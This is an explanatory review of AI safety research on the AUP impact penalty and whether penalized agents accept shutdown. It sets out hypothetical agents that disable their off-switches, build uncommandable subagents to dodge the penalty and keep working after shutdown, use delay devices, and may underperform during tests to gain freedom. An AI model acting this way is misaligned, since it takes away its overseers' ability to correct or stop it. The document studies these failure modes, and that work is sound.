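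The change does not by itself deal with the timer. An agent that will be off at the end of the epoch has the same long-term prospects for its primary goal, as for any other goal, whether or not it seized control. A variant of the delay device also remained possible after the redesign, as Turner acknowledged. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the early work on low impact, attributed this to the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. Attainable utility depends on what the agent will be able to do, so an agent that can restrict itself can change the measurement. Turner broadly agreed, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive. In the version Armstrong put to him, a second agent restricts the first.

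## Can the agent escape the penalty by building another agent?

AUP measures what one agent could achieve. If that agent builds a second one, the second agent's abilities affect the penalty only if they change what the first could achieve. The first agent may therefore gain by building another agent to do what the penalty discourages it from doing itself.

A commenter on Turner's 2018 post asked how an AUP agent would treat a plan to make copies of itself, including copies without an off-switch. The answer was that the agent would incur a penalty for switching on a copy, as long as it could model its successors. *Towards a New Impact Measure* claims more generally that creating a high-impact successor is "basically just as impactful as being that successor agent".

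Turner defended this claim by arguing that building a powerful successor changes the agent's own abilities, and AUP penalizes both increases and decreases. The agent's abilities rise if it could take control of the successor and fall if it couldn't, because the successor would then get in its way.

The same commenter asked whether the agent might use copies to slow people down instead of stopping them. The 2019 formula penalizes some such delays but not others. Suppose people plan to switch off the original at the end of this step, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which the original is on, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.67. If the copies delay people so that the original stays on for ten steps, its attainable utility rises from 1 to 6.51 and the penalty is about 3.7. If people switch off the original on time and then spend nine more steps hunting for the copies, its attainable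 utility stays at 1 and the penalty is zero.

### The corridor

Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020) gives a case in which the dilemma fails. An agent, A, starts at one end of a very long corridor in a gridworld and gets a primary reward of 1 for pressing a blue button at the other end. Every three squares, the top wall has an alcove containing a teleporter. If A reaches one, it can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

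The designers want A to walk to the button without gaining this power. They use a single auxiliary reward, which gives a large amount Ω for standing on a red button. No path leads to the red button, so A can only get there by teleporting. If A is k moves from a teleporter, it needs k + 1 steps to reach the red button, including the jump, so its attainable utility is Ω · γᵏ⁺¹. This attainable utility therefore measures how close A is to gaining this power.

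With Ω = 100 and γ = 0.9, and A starting two moves from a teleporter, the values are as follows.

| A's first move | Moves left to a teleporter | Attainable utility | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 2 | 72.9 | 0 |
| Steps nearer | 1 | 81 | 8.1 |
| Steps away | 3 | 65.61 | 7.29 |

These are unscaled values of the state A ends up in. Q-values include one more step of discounting, which multiplies both penalties by 0.9.

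The blue button is worth only 1, so A won't take a step that brings a penalty of 7 or 8. The alcoves alternate between one and two squares deep, so A can still do its job by following a zigzag path that keeps it exactly two moves from some teleporter the whole way. So far the penalty works as its designers intended.

### Why the second agent costs nothing

Suppose the parts for another robot are lying within A's reach, and A assembles them in the square beside it without moving. At every stage, A is still two moves from a teleporter, and going there itself is still the quickest way to the red button. Its attainable utility stays the same, so no step of the assembly has a penalty.

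When the subagent is finished, A does nothing for the rest of the episode, and doing nothing has no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The subagent walks to the teleporter in two moves and jumps to the blue button on the third. If building the subagent takes 10 turns and walking to the button would take A 30, the button is worth 0.9¹³, or about 0.25, with the subagent and 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, without it. A builds the subagent whenever that saves time.

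Turner asked how A collects a reward for something the subagent did. Armstrong had assumed that the blue button gives A the reward whenever any robot is on it. If A itself has to be on the button, the subagent can carry A there.

The subagent could still lower A's attainable utility by getting in its way. In Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), A prevents this by programming the subagent to wait two turns before doing as it pleases. If A started pursuing the auxiliary reward at once, the subagent couldn't interfere. A doesn't pursue that reward, though, and the subagent can act freely after the two turns.

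This also answers Turner's dilemma in general terms. Armstrong supposes that the subagent can see which policy A is following and can disassemble itself. A programs it to do so on its first turn if A has switched to pursuing an auxiliary reward, and otherwise to pursue the primary task. For any auxiliary reward, the Q-value of building the subagent is calculated as if A pursued that reward from the next step. The subagent would then disassemble itself and leave A where it would have been after waiting, so building and waiting have equal Q-values and the penalty is zero.

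The subagent doesn't even have to disassemble. Its behavior toward A could range from as helpful as possible to as obstructive as possible, and Armstrong would be surprised if nothing in that range left A exactly as well off as before. Turner's dilemma covers only the two ends of the range.

Armstrong separates having a subagent from building one, and says his argument is most open to criticism on the second. The proof assumes that A can build the subagent in a single action. A real project takes many steps and uses up materials, and a half-built robot that A could still reprogram might add to A's abilities. He suggests that A settle the subagent's program first and then build the machine around it. He has no proof that this always works, but he argues that nobody has shown it to be impossible, and that a highly intelligent agent would have many more ways to try than a human inventing gridworlds.

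An agent that can talk may not need any parts to build another agent. Another commenter described an AUP agent that persuades its operator to run code containing a new agent, which then takes over the world. The new agent gives the first one a high primary reward while keeping its prospects for every other reward about the same. Turner doubted that a takeover could leave those prospects unchanged, since the first agent would be much more secure afterward. The commenter answered that the new agent could cancel this out by making the other rewards correspondingly harder to earn.

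In 2018, Turner added intent verification, a test that rejects actions that don't help with the primary goal. Building a subagent can pass this test because a subagent is a good way to get the blue button pressed. A third commenter gave the example of an AI chauffeur that builds a self-driving car and starts it with a single action.

### What happens when people press the switch

The corridor has no off-switch, but Armstrong's argument is easy to extend to a case with one. Suppose people will switch A off after five steps. What A can gain from a subagent depends on whether A's primary reward continues after A is off.

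In the 2019 experiments, shutdown ends the episode, so the agent, A, gets no reward from a subagent that outlives it. A can still gain reward by building a subagent that disables A's off-switch, and the one-step formula doesn't penalize this. If A were pursuing an auxiliary reward, the subagent would disassemble itself and A would disable the switch, just as it would after waiting a step. Building the subagent therefore doesn't change how well A could pursue that reward. Once the subagent is built, A does nothing, which has no penalty, and the subagent disables the switch.

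A rollout prevents this. If A builds the subagent and then waits nine steps, A is still on at the end, whereas it would have been off if it had only waited. With the numbers from the Correction gridworld, the penalty is about 0.67, the same as if A itself had disabled the switch.

The other possibility is that the primary reward depends on the state of the world, regardless of whether A is on. Designers who want a floor cleaned may well define the reward this way. A can then build a subagent to clean the floor, let people switch A off, and still get the full reward. The rollout doesn't prevent this, because A is off at the end of both simulated runs and its attainable utilities are zero in both. The penalty is therefore zero, whatever the subagent is doing by then.

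In this second case, A meets the standard of the by-product claim, since it leaves its switch alone, lets people use it and doesn't switch itself off. But A is idle by then, and the subagent keeps working after people switch A off. They may have no switch for the subagent, and even if they do, the subagent has an ordinary incentive to survive. In *Appendix*, Armstrong describes the subagent's goal as the primary reward minus the penalty on A, which includes no term that penalizes the subagent for protecting itself.

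This is why Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to build only corrigible agents. AUP has no such requirement, and adding one would be difficult without defining what counts as an agent.

### Penalties that refer to the agent itself

Armstrong calls a penalty "indexical" if it refers to the agent's own abilities. AUP is indexical because it measures how well A could do on each auxiliary reward. Relative reachability is too, because it measures which states A could reach. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a penalty that is not indexical, which Armstrong calls "twenty billion questions". It compares the expected values of a long list of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with a baseline, no matter which machine changed them.

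The baseline matters as much as the measure, as Krakovna pointed out to Armstrong. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) argues that a subagent defeats all of these penalties under the stepwise baseline, including twenty billion questions. Once the subagent exists, the original agent only has to do nothing, and each step then matches its baseline exactly.

A can't reset the inaction baseline by standing still. Armstrong's results for this baseline are:

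| Method | Can A build a subagent? | Does the subagent neutralize the penalty? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Mostly |

The last two rows differ because building a subagent lets A escape a penalty on gains in ability but not a penalty on losses. A and the subagent working together can achieve at least as much as A can alone. So if the penalty keeps A from becoming less able, the pair can't have become less able either. But keeping A from becoming more able doesn't limit the pair, which may be able to do almost anything.

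Armstrong's second gridworld shows this with a red button that any robot can walk to. A starts eight squares from the button, and the auxiliary reward is for pressing it. A short corridor to the blue button passes right next to the red one, while a long winding corridor stays at least eight squares from it. If the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, A's attainable utility is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, at the start and 0.9 beside the red button. Walking down the short corridor would therefore bring A a penalty of up to 0.47 per step. If the subagent walks down it instead, A stays eight squares from the red button, so A's attainable utility stays at 0.43 and there is no penalty.

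A subagent can get around the same penalties that protected the off-switch in the gridworlds by counting gains, which is a problem for the by-product claim. Relative reachability does well in Armstrong's table because the original method ignores gains. If designers make it count gains to protect the switch, they also give it AUP's weakness. Armstrong notes that the difference between the two methods depends on how the penalty treats gains and losses, not on whether it measures states or rewards.

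The penalty still restricts the subagent somewhat. If the subagent pressed the red button, A could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, which would raise A's attainable utility and trigger a penalty. So the subagent can gain the power to press the button but can't use it without A being penalized. Armstrong says this turns AUP into something like twenty billion questions. The subagent keeps a lot of freedom, because rewards chosen to measure an agent's power may not be good at detecting what a powerful agent does.

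### Why A gives up control

The trick in the second gridworld fails if the subagent obeys A. Suppose A could shout "go south!" when the subagent is next to the red button, and the subagent would step onto it. A's best plan for the auxiliary reward would then be to shout, so its attainable utility would be 0.9 and the penalty would return. A penalty on gains therefore gives A an incentive to build a subagent that it can't command.

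This arrangement is close to the worst possible for shutdown, because people who notice the subagent might order A to stop it, and A would be unable to. An AUP agent with an obedient assistant would be easier to correct, but AUP penalizes it more.

AUP also penalizes A for losing abilities. If A gives its only pair of legs to the subagent, A can no longer reach the red button by itself, so it has to keep enough control over the subagent to make up for this. In Armstrong's solution, the subagent would go to the red button if A ordered it to, but would always take exactly as long as A would have taken at the start. He compares this to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card in case you need more.

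In his most extreme version, the subagent is in effect A with fewer restrictions, and A sits in a box inside it and never says anything. The subagent has promised to obey A's orders in certain circumstances that will never arise, and these promises keep A's attainable utilities at their baseline values.

Designers might try to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but they would have to define what a subagent is. Armstrong gives the example of a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south. But a simple robot programmed to go straight ahead can't turn south either, and it isn't obvious why a penalty should treat momentum and programming differently.

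A commenter on the same post raised the related problem of responsibility. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, the blame depends on things like Carl's age, and AUP can't tell a child from an assistant or a stranger. The commenter concluded that a robust measure would have to include details of the particular environment. Turner thought responsibility was a red herring and that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. But the evidence he had in mind concerned side effects, and experiments with an agent that can't build anything don't test the subagent problem.

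### How free is the subagent?

Flo, who summarized *Appendix* for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that the subagent would be so free. Having to keep all of A's prospects level might limit what it can do. Flo also suggested that building a powerful general subagent could itself lower all of A's attainable utilities. An agent pursuing a single auxiliary reward might do best by building a specialized helper for it, and A can't build that helper once it has used its parts on a general subagent.

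Armstrong replied that the subagent is only mildly constrained, because it can adjust the penalty directly by helping or weakening A. Flo answered that building an agent that will weaken A should bring a large penalty at the start, unless the weakening is reversible. Armstrong pointed to his later argument that the subagent needs to follow a rule only on its first turn. This answers Flo's first worry for the one-step formula. The second worry is harder to dismiss. A subagent that disassembles itself returns its parts, but the work may have used up energy, and the subagent would then have to find a way to compensate A.

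A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* offered a different defense of impact penalties, arguing that a stepwise baseline shouldn't be expected to catch delayed effects without rollouts, whether or not a subagent is involved. With rollouts, the designers can choose auxiliary rewards that the subagent is bound to affect, such as a reward for being in any state except the starting one. If A does nothing, the reward is zero. If A builds a subagent and then does nothing, the subagent changes something, so the reward is no longer zero and A is penalized. The designers only have to identify the starting state, so they don't need to define a subagent.

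Armstrong gave two answers. First, if the rollouts use the no-op, the stepwise baseline becomes an inaction baseline once A builds the subagent, so his results for the inaction baseline apply. In the corridor, the subagent couldn't press the red button but could still use the teleporter. Second, showing that a subagent brings some penalty isn't enough, because the designers will set the penalty low enough for A to do useful work. A subagent that can finely control A's prospects may well be the way to get that work done with the least penalty.

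The commenter agreed that the comparison matters and gave a reason to expect it to favor building the subagent. Stepwise rollouts can repeatedly penalize an agent for ordinary corrections, such as steering on a winding road, because letting go of the wheel at any moment would lead to a crash. An agent that builds a driver and then does nothing avoids all the later penalties.

The commenter's proposal also has a gap when people are about to switch A off. Auxiliary rewards that stop at shutdown can't measure what the subagent does afterwards, however well the designers choose them.

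### Turner's answer: penalize the agent's own goal

Turner accepted the problem and, in a comment on *Appendix*, called it "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". In February 2020 he responded by working out the version of AUP that penalizes an agent for becoming better able to pursue its own goal, since an agent would seek power to gain that ability.

The simplest version puts the primary reward R into the old formula:

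penalty = λ · | Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅) | / Q_R(s, ∅).

Turner then changed three things. The old formula includes the reward an action earns immediately, so it would penalize the agent for doing its job. He replaced the Q-values in the numerator with V_R, the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect starting from the state the action leads to.

Next, he changed the denominator from Q_R(s, ∅) to V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅), the amount the agent loses by waiting. Dividing by Q_R(s, ∅) makes the penalty weaker as the agent becomes more powerful, when it should become stronger. He thinks that going from 90 to 99 percent of the best possible score is more dangerous than going from 50 to 90, because the last few points probably require taking power away from people.

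Finally, he penalized only gains. Many cautious plans lower the best score the agent could still get, and he didn't want to discourage them. The full objective is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · max(0, E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)]) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)),

where s′ is the next state after action a, and s″ is the next state after doing nothing. If the denominator is zero because doing nothing is already the best choice, the agent does nothing.

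One might object that the agent maximizes R_AUP, not R, so it could become much better at R_AUP while keeping its measured ability at R low. Turner's answer is an inequality. R_AUP equals R minus a penalty that is never negative, so no policy can earn more R_AUP than R. For every state,

V_R(s) ≥ V_R_AUP(s).

If the penalty keeps V_R low, then V_R_AUP must also stay low. This removes the reason to build the kind of subagent Armstrong first described. A would build the subagent to help achieve its primary goal, but a subagent that holds down A's attainable utility now also holds down A's ability to achieve that goal.

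The inequality limits how high V_R_AUP can go but doesn't prevent it from growing. If V_R stays at 100, V_R_AUP could still rise from 1 to 100. Turner mentions this in a footnote and doesn't consider it a serious problem.

### What the new version does to the off-switch

In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner guessed that using the agent's own goal in the penalty would protect the off switch. He suggested that disabling the switch might help an unrestrained maximizer much more than it helps the AUP agent, whose penalty limits what it can do with the extra time. The penalty for disabling the switch would then exceed the benefit.

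The new equation is less reassuring. Suppose the robot from the first example is again three moves from a square worth 1, with γ = 0.9, but people are about to cut the power and the task ends at the square. Disabling the switch leads to a state worth 0.81, and doing nothing leads to a state worth 0. The denominator is 0.729, so the penalty is λ × 0.81 / 0.729, or 1.11λ.

Suppose nobody is about to cut the power. A step toward the square leads to a state worth 0.9, while waiting leads to one worth 0.81. The denominator is 0.081, so the penalty is λ × 0.09 / 0.081, which is again 1.11λ. Under the new scaling, any best action that earns nothing immediately has a penalty of λ / γ, whether it disables a switch or is an ordinary step. In the old version, the penalty for disabling the switch was far larger than the penalty for an ordinary step.

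The agent still has slightly more reason to accept shutdown than to abandon its work, because disabling the switch adds a penalized step and delays the reward. The last move has no penalty, because the agent has nothing more to gain once it reaches the square.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | The agent does nothing if λ is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to the square, no shutdown coming | 0.81 | 2.11λ | 0.38 |
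| Disable the switch, then walk | 0.729 | 3.01λ | 0.24 |

When λ is between 0.24 and 0.38, the robot does its job if left alone and accepts shutdown if someone interferes. If the square is worth 10 instead of 1, both limits are ten times higher, because the penalty doesn't grow with the reward. With that larger reward, the robot would disable its switch at λ = 0.67.

Turner tested the new equation on the Correction gridworld. The agent resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the old model-free agent resisted until λ reached 1. This is a large improvement in one respect, because the one-step comparison no longer lets the agent disable the switch early without a penalty, since the denominator shrinks along with the numerator.

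Turner notes, however, that the penalty comes from following the best route before the goal. If the goal is worth 1 and each step is penalized by about λ, a plan with eight penalized steps would roughly account for the lower limit of one eighth. On that reading, the agent accepts shutdown because the total penalty for the trip is too large, and it might refuse the same trip in a room with no switch.

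One clear benefit of penalizing only gains is that the agent is no longer penalized for obeying an order to switch itself off, since running a shutdown routine lowers V_R. The agent still loses whatever primary reward it could have earned by staying on, and the equation has no term that offsets this loss.

Critics also objected that the new version gives up AUP's original purpose. Random auxiliary rewards can lead to a penalty for breaking a vase, but the new version doesn't penalize the breakage if the agent's own goal has nothing to do with vases. One critic said that Turner had tested the new version only on the shutdown gridworld. Turner maintained that it merely hadn't been thoroughly validated.

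### The subagents that remain

Armstrong found a way around the new equation too, building on an objection by a commenter called Ofer. Suppose A needs 10 turns to build a subagent, which then needs 3 turns to press the blue button. A programs the subagent to hold A back for a turn before starting if A finishes on time, but to start immediately if A paused once while building it. Neither makes progress during the turn when A is held back.

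| | Subagent finished | Turns lost afterwards | Button pressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A never pauses | Turn 10 | 1 | Turn 14 |
| A pauses once | Turn 11 | 0 | Turn 14 |

At each turn, building the second agent and pausing lead to the same expected primary reward, so the numerator of the penalty is zero. The second agent serves as the delay device from the 2018 discussion. Using the primary reward as the auxiliary one doesn't help, because the trick makes the values of acting and waiting equal without making either value low.

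The equation implies that Turner's denominator offers some protection here. If pausing is exactly as good as the best available action, the denominator is also zero, and the agent has to do nothing. If A makes building very slightly better than pausing, the numerator and denominator are both tiny, and their ratio restores the full penalty of about λ. To avoid the penalty, A needs something that makes pausing worse without making building look like a gain in ability. A small immediate reward for each building step would work, because immediate reward enters the denominator but not the numerator. Armstrong assumes only that building the subagent is close to the best plan, which leaves room for such cases.

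Turner thought the new agent might also build a subagent just to smooth out small fluctuations in its measured ability, although he saw easier ways to do that than creating something all-powerful. More generally, one of the main remaining flaws he saw was the incentive to commit to permanent inaction as early as possible. An agent can sometimes restrict itself without a subagent. In Armstrong's second gridworld, A could disable its own ability to turn while walking, then go straight past the red button because it could no longer turn toward it.

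## Can a penalty strong enough to protect the switch leave the agent useful?

An agent that never does anything will never disable its off-switch. The gridworld agent that left its switch alone once λ was above 1 came close to doing nothing, because at that penalty no goal was worth reaching. Designers need a penalty that protects the switch and still lets the agent do its job. In comments on TurnTrout's 2018 post, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah both doubted that AUP provides one.

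### A supervisor's signal or an obstacle

Krakovna was doubtful, first pointing out that the button in Turner's shutdown gridworld could represent either a supervisor's signal or an ordinary obstacle. To behave correctly in both cases, the agent would have to know where the obstacle came from. AUP would not use this information, because its penalty depends only on what the agent could achieve.

Another commenter made a similar point about correction in general. A household robot should accept the pieces of a broken vase as the new desired state if the homeowner broke it on purpose to make a kaleidoscope, but not if a child broke it by accident.

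Turner replied that designers can raise the budget N if the agent isn't overcoming obstacles. He didn't want to require the agent to distinguish the two cases, because he thought removing the survival incentive was extremely important.

His three-square example shows what raising N does. The impact unit is 0.5, and the robot gets 1 for reaching the rightmost square. Suppose one of three things is about to stop the robot, and the robot can prevent it with a single action. The table gives the task's value minus the penalty, and the robot acts if the result is above zero.

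| What will happen if the robot does nothing | Result at N = 1 | Result at N = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gate closes off the rightmost square | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| A falling crate destroys the robot | −1 | 0.33 |
| A person switches the robot off | −1 | 0.33 |

The gate affects only one of the three auxiliary utilities, so a budget of 1 lets the robot hold it open and still protects the switch. The crate affects all three, as the off-switch does, so any budget above 2 lets the robot both step out of the crate's way and disable the switch.

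Krakovna asked whether raising N might also affect the agent's incentives about shutdown. Turner answered that N is in the denominator of the penalty. That is true, but it supports her worry, because a larger denominator reduces every penalty, including the one for disabling the switch.

He also argued that there is no real trade-off. Suppose people run a gridworld on a computer and raise N until the agent gets past a simulated obstacle. If the agent later realizes that it is in a simulation, its impact unit is still the effect of some small simulated movement. Stopping people from switching off the real computer would have a far larger impact and so incur a massive penalty. This argument works when the obstacle matters much less to the agent than the switch does. It doesn't cover a warehouse robot, because a real crate can stop the robot as completely as a real switch can.

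### Causing an event and preventing it

Krakovna also objected that AUP penalizes preventing an event as much as causing it. Suppose the agent's only auxiliary reward has an attainable utility of 1 while a vase is intact and 0.5 once it is broken. Compared with doing nothing, knocking the vase off a table lowers the attainable utility by 0.5, and catching a vase that is already falling raises it by 0.5, so PENALTY is the same for both actions.

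The 2019 scaling penalizes catching the vase more than breaking it. SCALE is what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, which is 1 if the vase is safe and 0.5 if it is falling. At λ = 0.67, the penalty is therefore about 0.34 for breaking the vase and 0.67 for catching it.

Designers can remove this problem by penalizing only losses, as Krakovna noted. But disabling an off-switch also prevents an event, so the agent would regain its survival incentive.

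The same rule discourages an agent from preventing damage that its own earlier actions would cause. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the predicted damage to the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. AUP penalizes it again for closing the door, because doing so saves a vase that would otherwise break.

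One proposed remedy is to return to the inaction baseline, which gives the robot a reason to undo its side effects, and to keep rewarding it for the finished task so that it doesn't undo the task too. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the robot a new incentive to prevent shutdown, because it continues to collect reward after the work is done.

### The car that has to stay on the road

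Krakovna's main example was a car that will crash unless the agent steers. Doing nothing leads to the crash, so AUP treats staying on the road as a large impact. The penalty for steering grows with the harm the crash would do.

Suppose N is 1, the impact unit is 0.5 and the reward for arriving is 1. If a crash into an empty field would lower the agent's average attainable utility by 0.1, the penalty for steering past the field is 0.2. If a crash into a crowd would lower it by 0.6, the penalty for steering past the crowd is 1.2, which exceeds the reward for arriving. The agent therefore steers past the field but lets go of the wheel beside the crowd. Krakovna thought it very important to avoid this kind of failure.

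The off-switch makes the problem worse if the crash would also destroy the agent. Steering then restores all the agent's attainable utilities, just as disabling a switch would, so each action carries a penalty of 2/N. Suppose the agent takes over a moving car with ten such bends ahead. Steering through them carries a total penalty of 20/N, so the agent completes the drive only if N is above 20. If people try to switch it off on the way, disabling the switch adds another 2/N, and the agent will do that too once N is above 22. The designers therefore have to set N between 20 and 22, a range that changes with the number of bends.

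Doing nothing is also a poor standard for judging the rest of the drive. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Under AUP's formula, the agent might even score better by spilling it. If an auxiliary reward depends on a full cup, keeping the cup upright counts as a gain compared with the crash, and AUP penalizes gains.

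Lindner and colleagues suggest a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road, but say that this is hard to define in a way that doesn't depend on the task. They call the design of safe defaults for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties for such tasks. Naiff and Goel raise the same concern about any task that takes a series of actions and becomes harmful if it stops suddenly.

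Making road-following the default wouldn't by itself weaken the protection of the switch. If people cut the agent's power while it follows the road, the default still ends in shutdown, and disabling the switch still counts as a gain. However, somebody has to write a safe default for each kind of work.

### One action, or a seat in a laboratory

Turner suggested that the agent could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. It would then incur one penalty for the whole trip instead of one at every bend. Krakovna called the idea clever but gave several reasons why it doesn't solve the problem.

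With one penalty for the whole trip, the agent has more trouble learning which part of its behavior caused the impact. The comparison also starts from the moment of launch, so it counts people's later reactions to the car as the agent's impact, a problem the stepwise baseline was supposed to avoid. Designers also may not know when doing nothing will become dangerous, so they can't always arrange for a single action to cover that period.

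Turner granted that ordinary AUP is too harsh on driving. He hoped that intent verification would prevent bad behavior after the launch, but he acknowledged Shah's point that needing another part of the proposal to fix each problem was a reason for caution. The suggestion also creates a problem for shutdown, because a car that drives itself is a second agent, and the penalty on the first agent does nothing to make the second accept its own off-switch.

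Krakovna also thought low impact was the wrong aim, because people want to build general AI to have a large beneficial impact. Turner answered that he didn't expect low impact to secure good outcomes in the long run either. He wrote that even with a perfect measure, somebody would eventually "push the impact dial too far".

He wanted to use the agent as a "safe technical oracle", a system that would help people solve specific problems in AI safety. He was pleased that the penalty would keep such an agent from improving itself very far. When Krakovna later warned that doing nothing can be dangerous, he suggested that the agent could be kept in a laboratory, where doing nothing seems harmless.

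The laboratory is probably the best setting for the by-product claim, since an AI adviser there rarely has to protect itself from anything except its operators. But its advice is useful only if it changes something outside the laboratory. Armstrong and Levinstein considered exempting the AI's message from the penalty, but warned that the message could still be very dangerous. An adviser with this exemption might leave the switch untouched and persuade its operators not to use it.

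They also describe a more limited exemption. Suppose people will buy one of 1,000 stocks, chosen by the AI if it is on and at random if it is off. The buyers later announce whether their stock beat all the others. The penalty compares only the worlds in which they announce that it did, so the AI can pick the best stock but should otherwise leave the world as it would be after a lucky random pick. This works for picking from a list, where luck could have produced the same answer, but it is much less helpful for a problem that nobody would solve by luck.

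### How designers would set the allowance

The agent's allowance is N times the impact unit. In the 2019 version, lowering λ has the same effect as raising the allowance. TurnTrout proposes to start with a small N, raise it slowly and stop as soon as the agent is useful.

Turner would start with a small impact allowance because an agent with a large one might pretend to be harmless during tests, whereas an agent with a tiny one can only do its best with what it has. The limited agent could in theory perform badly so that people would give a later version more freedom, but Turner expects AUP to penalize cooperation with that later version for the impact it leads to.

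Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that designers using this procedure might take a million steps through settings at which the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one on the next step. Lindner and colleagues add that with a fixed step size, this jump might happen every time.

Suppose people will switch the agent off halfway through a task. It can leave the switch alone, for a task value of 0.5 and an impact of 0.1, or disable the switch and finish, for a task value of 1 and an impact of 1.1. To score each option, the agent divides the impact by the allowance and subtracts the result from the task value.

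| Allowance | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it disables the switch | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −10 | Nothing |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | −1.75 | Half the task |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.63 | Disables the switch |

The safe range runs from 0.2 to 2. Designers who start at 0.1 and double the allowance each time will land inside it, while those who add 3 each time will miss it. Turner later proved more generally that increasing the allowance carefully is safe if every catastrophic plan has sufficiently more impact than the useful ones. The safe range is then wide relative to its lower end, so designers also need to start with a very small allowance, such as the impact of making one paperclip.

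The proof assumes this gap between useful and catastrophic plans. For the falling crate, the gap is zero, so no step size helps. The gap may also shrink as agents become better at prediction. Lindner and colleagues note that many real environments are chaotic, so even an ordinary movement changes a great deal later. An agent that can predict those changes receives a heavy penalty for everything it does. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that in many cases no safe range exists, because the mere news that the AI had done something might affect economic policy or the future of AI research.

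It is also hard for designers to know when to stop raising the allowance. They can see when the agent starts doing useful work, but they can't see when it becomes willing to disable its switch unless they try to switch it off at each setting. Turner agreed with the researcher Abram Demski that greedy people could abuse the scheme, since they will want to raise the allowance further to get a little more from an agent that already works. Turner knew of no automatic way to find the lowest allowance that is both workable and safe without bringing in human values.

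Learning agents complicate the procedure, because the order that is safest for deployment can be bad for training. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner trained agents on a larger grid-based game by starting with a weak penalty and strengthening it, from a λ of 0.001 to a default of 0.1. This let them learn the task before they learned to avoid side effects. If λ was too large, an agent didn't have time to adapt and chose to do nothing. If the game had an off-switch, an agent trained with a weak penalty first might learn to disable the switch and have to unlearn this later.

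### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Shah argued more broadly that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (it doesn't depend on human values), safe (it prevents every catastrophic plan) and useful (it still lets the AI do something worthwhile) all at once.

It is easy to design a penalty that is objective and safe if the agent doesn't also have to be useful. A penalty of 1.01 for every action except the no-op is both, but the agent never does anything. Shah observed that this penalty met all of Turner's criteria for a good impact measure except being a "natural kind", a simple concept that captures what people mean by impact. Turner replied that being a natural kind was one of the criteria. Shah answered that people can disagree about what is natural, but would agree that an agent that does nothing is useless.

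As a test case, he tentatively claimed that AUP couldn't design an elder-care robot with low impact. If it could, he expected the same agent to carry out a catastrophic plan for some other goal. He was partly reassured by approval incentives, which discourage actions that would make people switch the agent off. But even if an agent knows people want it to stop an asteroid, it can't do so if the penalty is too large. Relying more on approval also makes the proposal less objective.

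Turner warned against concluding that something is impossible because nobody has yet seen how to do it. He had worked on AUP for two months and doubted he had spent five minutes thinking about how to relax it. Shah then softened his claim. He said he hadn't proved it, but he wanted any proposal to explain clearly why the argument didn't apply. In 2019 he still expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two properties.

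The crate and the off-switch are a small example of Shah's conflict. An objective penalty doesn't distinguish between them, so the agent either lets the crate destroy it or may disable the switch. Distinguishing them requires some account of whose interventions count. Still, one setting can protect a switch and allow some work, since full AUP passed all five of the 2019 gridworlds with a single λ. But in the four levels that had work to do, the agent could finish without first having to protect itself.

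Krakovna doubted that an impact penalty was the right tool for shutdown. She thought a technique made specifically for interruption might counteract the survival incentive without crippling the agent, and wanted researchers to look for one before agreeing "to pay such a high price for interruptibility". She wasn't certain how much usefulness the agent would lose and called for experiments in more complex environments.

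Turner argued that the penalty on gains is worth the lost usefulness because it does more than protect the switch. Without it, the agent could become vastly more capable, and the rest of the impact measure would have to be exactly right. If designers want to limit the agent's power anyway, protecting the switch takes away little additional usefulness. If they want an agent that steers cars and catches falling vases, they would do better to penalize only losses and protect the switch some other way. However, a direct rule against interfering with the switch would bring back the problem of defining interference.

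## Does the effect hold outside small gridworlds?

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested whether AUP still prevents side effects outside small gridworlds, in a game with billions of states. The game has no off-switch, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether agents accept shutdown as a by-product of the penalty. They show what happens when an agent is trained with the penalty at a larger scale.

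### The SafeLife experiments

The game, SafeLife, is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. Small disturbances can spread chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. The agent earns reward for keeping gray cells alive in marked areas in three of the four tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth.

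The levels also contain patterns of green cells, which the task reward ignores. Turner and colleagues scored side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had left them alone. An agent that never disturbs them scores 0, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

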